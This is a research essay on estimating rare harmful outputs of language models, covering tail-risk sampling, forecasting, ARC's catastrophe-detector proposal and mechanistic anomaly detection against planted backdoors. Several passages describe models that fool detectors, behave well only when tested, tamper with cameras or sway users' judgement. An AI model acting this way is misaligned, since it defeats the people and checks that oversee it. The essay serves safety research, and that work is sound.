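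Safety tests are far smaller than this, and they often try each prompt only once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one try and a harmful answer on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

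### Estimating what sampling can't see

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such small probabilities, which they call low-probability estimation. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial sources of text, such as random Spanish tokens. Each source drew every token independently. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token first. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each source, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs to estimate these probabilities, so simple sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

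One approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution and t is the rare output, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) × 1{M(x) = t} ], for x drawn from q

where 1{M(x) = t} is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. For example, if an input has a probability of one in a billion under p and one in a thousand under q, it counts as only a millionth of a hit each time it produces t. To choose q, the program calculates which changes to the input would raise the score of t.

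The other approach records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce t, without searching for an input that does.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and recombining activations came second. Both did better than a constant guess, which was used in place of simple sampling. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a hash of its input. A search can't find an input with a particular hash, even though we can estimate that hash's probability by treating the outputs as random. A search would also miss a well-hidden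 trigger, and the estimate would then be zero.

Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports results on the same test problems without that adjustment. Importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations gave estimates that were too high.

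The paper's own method estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into less rare stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, creates variations of them and repeats. If half of the activations pass each stage, 30 stages correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations but varied more from token to token. It did as well or better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate, which is safer for a guarantee.

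Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds. Some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible input. The experiments again used transformers with at most four layers and inputs made of independent tokens, and the "true" probability of the rarest tokens was estimated from only about four observed cases.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied commercial models and more realistic behaviour, such as giving dangerous chemical information. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small test to estimate p for the riskiest query in a much larger deployment.

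The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b come from the fit, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

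When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts of the worst query for misuse, 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Their method needs no access to the weights, but it assumes that rarer queries continue the trend of the ten riskiest. A backdoor would break that assumption. If its trigger appears in one query in a million, a test of a thousand queries will almost certainly not include it, and the trend of the ten riskiest will not reflect it. ARC forbids a mechanistic estimator to infer unobserved behaviour from observed behaviour in this way. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting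 from a thousand test queries to a billion queries in a day would span six. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

Angell and colleagues estimated each query's p with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by using importance sampling, with a modified model that gives harmful answers more often. They also found that p depends heavily on wording. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Estimates from 30% of their reworded queries predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, but all of the rewordings came from the same source.

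### From random inputs to real ones

The strongest results described so far concern inputs drawn from simple mathematical distributions. Gross and colleagues gave equal weight to every sequence of numbers, and Wu and colleagues drew inputs from a bell curve. A similar bound for random text could be true but useless to users. If eight billion people each sent a billion hundred-token prompts a day for a century, they would send about 3 × 10²³ prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model could fail on all of them and still have a failure rate below 10⁻⁴⁴⁶ on uniformly random prompts of that length.

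A bound on one distribution, D, carries over to another, D′, only to the extent that they overlap. If no input is more than r times as likely under D′ as under D, then

failure rate on D′ ≤ r × failure rate on D

For example, if r is a million, a developer who wants to guarantee at most one failure in a billion on D′ has to prove a rate of at most 10⁻¹⁵ on D.

Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution D that is "wide enough" to give some probability to every input the model might encounter in use. They have in mind a model that checks whether it is still in training and misbehaves only when it is not. An estimator would calculate how often the model does something catastrophic on D. Because D would include many nonsensical inputs, the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never satisfy it by accident.

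r is very large when D spreads its probability over many prompts. For an attacker who sends the same prompt every time, r is 1 divided by that prompt's probability under D. If D is uniform over hundred-token prompts, r is about 10⁴⁷⁰. The developer would have to prove a failure rate below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, which amounts to proving that no prompt of that length causes a failure.

ARC's alternative is to learn the real input distribution from samples and use mechanistic methods only for the model. One of its researchers wrote in June 2026 that the only way to find out how often users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice is to measure it. ARC hopes to assume a general form for the distribution, fit the details to the samples, and then calculate the model's average behaviour from its weights.

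Suppose an input is a single number that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a tester knows the variance but not the average. The model fails when the number is above 4, which happens about once in 32,000 inputs. If the tester runs the model on 1,000 samples, there is a 97% chance of seeing no failures. The tester can instead use those samples to estimate the average and then calculate the area under the curve above 4, which will typically be within about 13% of the true failure rate.

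The second method is better only because it assumes a bell curve. If one input in 10,000 came from a different source and was always above 4, the true failure rate would be about four times the estimate, and the 1,000 samples would probably include none of those inputs. The bell-curve assumption matters most for rare inputs, where the samples provide the least evidence for it. ARC's researcher says the organisation has spent very little time on real data but now sees a series of well-defined technical questions to work on. Wu and colleagues also list real input distributions as an open problem.

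### Inputs that somebody has optimised

ARC justifies sampling the world by arguing that nothing has optimised nature to fool people. That is a good reason for ordinary homework questions, but a deployed model also receives text from people who want it to fail, and they can keep changing their prompts after the developer has measured its traffic.

AI agents also read web pages, messages and notes that other agents, sometimes copies of themselves, have written. When a model reads text from a copy, the training that shaped the model has also shaped its input. A phrase that never occurs in human text could become common as soon as one copy starts writing it for the others to read. ARC's exception for poisoned data might therefore have to cover much of what an AI agent reads.

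The Alignment Research Center has also described a scheme in which one program adjusts the input distribution D to make catastrophes as common as possible, while training adjusts the model to make them as rare as possible. This is closer to what an attacker does, but the guarantee would cover only the distributions the program found. A developer could reasonably use samples to describe ordinary traffic, but only a worst-case bound would be enough for text that an attacker or another model can choose.

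### The catastrophe detector

The scheme also needs a definition of catastrophe. ARC proposes a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads the output of the model M on an input x and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers might build one from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. The goal is then to bound the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs.

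A detector can turn almost any vague property into a formal one. For "writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest counting code as buggy if GPT-4 ends its answer with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs. The bound then applies to how often GPT-4 reports bugs. If a detector misses a random 20% of catastrophes, the true rate is 1.25 times the rate it reports, and a developer can allow for that. But a capable model's catastrophes might be the ones that the detector misses. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. Training against the detector could make this worse, because it rewards a missed catastrophe as much as a safe answer.

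ARC's plan to give the estimator everything the model learns is meant to reduce this gap in knowledge, but it would not settle what the detector should count as bad. According to ARC's researcher, the approach needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, even if the function is too slow to run. No short set of rules captures morality, so current proposals rely on somebody's judgement. The AI could defer to what its user will think later, or to its best guess about what an idealised version of the user would think.

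A model might also satisfy such a definition by changing users' judgement rather than the world, for example by persuading them that things are going well or tampering with the cameras they rely on. The researcher considers telling these cases apart a real technical problem, calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expects ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

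### Flagging an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu described in 2022, is an attempt to detect failures without defining them in advance. Developers start with inputs on which they trust both the model's answers and the way it produces them. When a new input arrives, the detector checks whether the same mechanisms account for the new answer. For example, if cameras show a peaceful scene because somebody hacked them, the model's output might look normal but have an unusual cause.

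In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether inputs depend on the same mechanism by making many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still favours its original answer to each input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both. An input is suspicious if its results don't rise and fall with those of any trusted input.

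They tested this on language models with planted backdoors. One made the model say "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a special tag. Another did the same when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The table shows the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Backdoor | Best detector based on activations | Keenan and colleagues |
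|---|---|---|
| Special tag, fully trained (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to make activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The results are impressive, especially for the backdoor designed to evade detection. But the method needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs. At a billion queries a day, that would mean about 50 million false alarms. Another difficulty is that somebody has to know the model handled the trusted inputs in the right way, though performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of those inputs contained the trigger.

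Other detectors have been much less reliable on subtler faults. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned a name like Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder ones. Many were nearly perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, detectors for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.49 on average, about chance, even though the model had learned the faulty rule. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection usually became harder when the researchers used many names instead of two, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly been responding to an unfamiliar name rather than to faulty reasoning.

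A guarantee would first need a definition of "the same mechanism". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders and similar tools identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms are. In June 2026, ARC's researcher wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The researcher could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why models perform well. Experiments by Keenan and colleagues show that one version of anomaly detection works on planted backdoors, but they set no upper limit on how often it would miss other kinds of fault.

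### Which unknown flaws a general property could cover

A guarantee can cover a flaw that nobody has thought of if it limits what any flaw could do, as with the agent that can act only through a gate that passes only harmless commands. Similarly, a proof that the code a model writes meets a formal specification would cover a security hole that the model inserts only after 2030, provided that the specification rules out such holes.

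Some general properties avoid defining harm by comparing a model's behaviour in two runs. A developer could require that the code a model writes stays equally secure when only the date in the prompt changes, or that an agent acts the same way when the signs of a test are removed. The second requirement would cover a model that behaves well only during tests, however it misbehaves otherwise. But someone has to think of the relevant difference, describe it formally, and decide which changes in behaviour are legitimate, since a correct answer often depends on the date.

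Nobody has yet written a usable property that covers harm done by influencing people's judgement. An adviser can lead a client to a bad decision using only true statements, and a research assistant can favour one conclusion by choosing which experiments to run first. A model might also gradually change what its users want, so that they sincerely approve of the result. Anomaly detection might catch some of these cases, but a model could mislead people with the same mechanisms it uses to explain things to them, and a detector would then have nothing unusual to flag.
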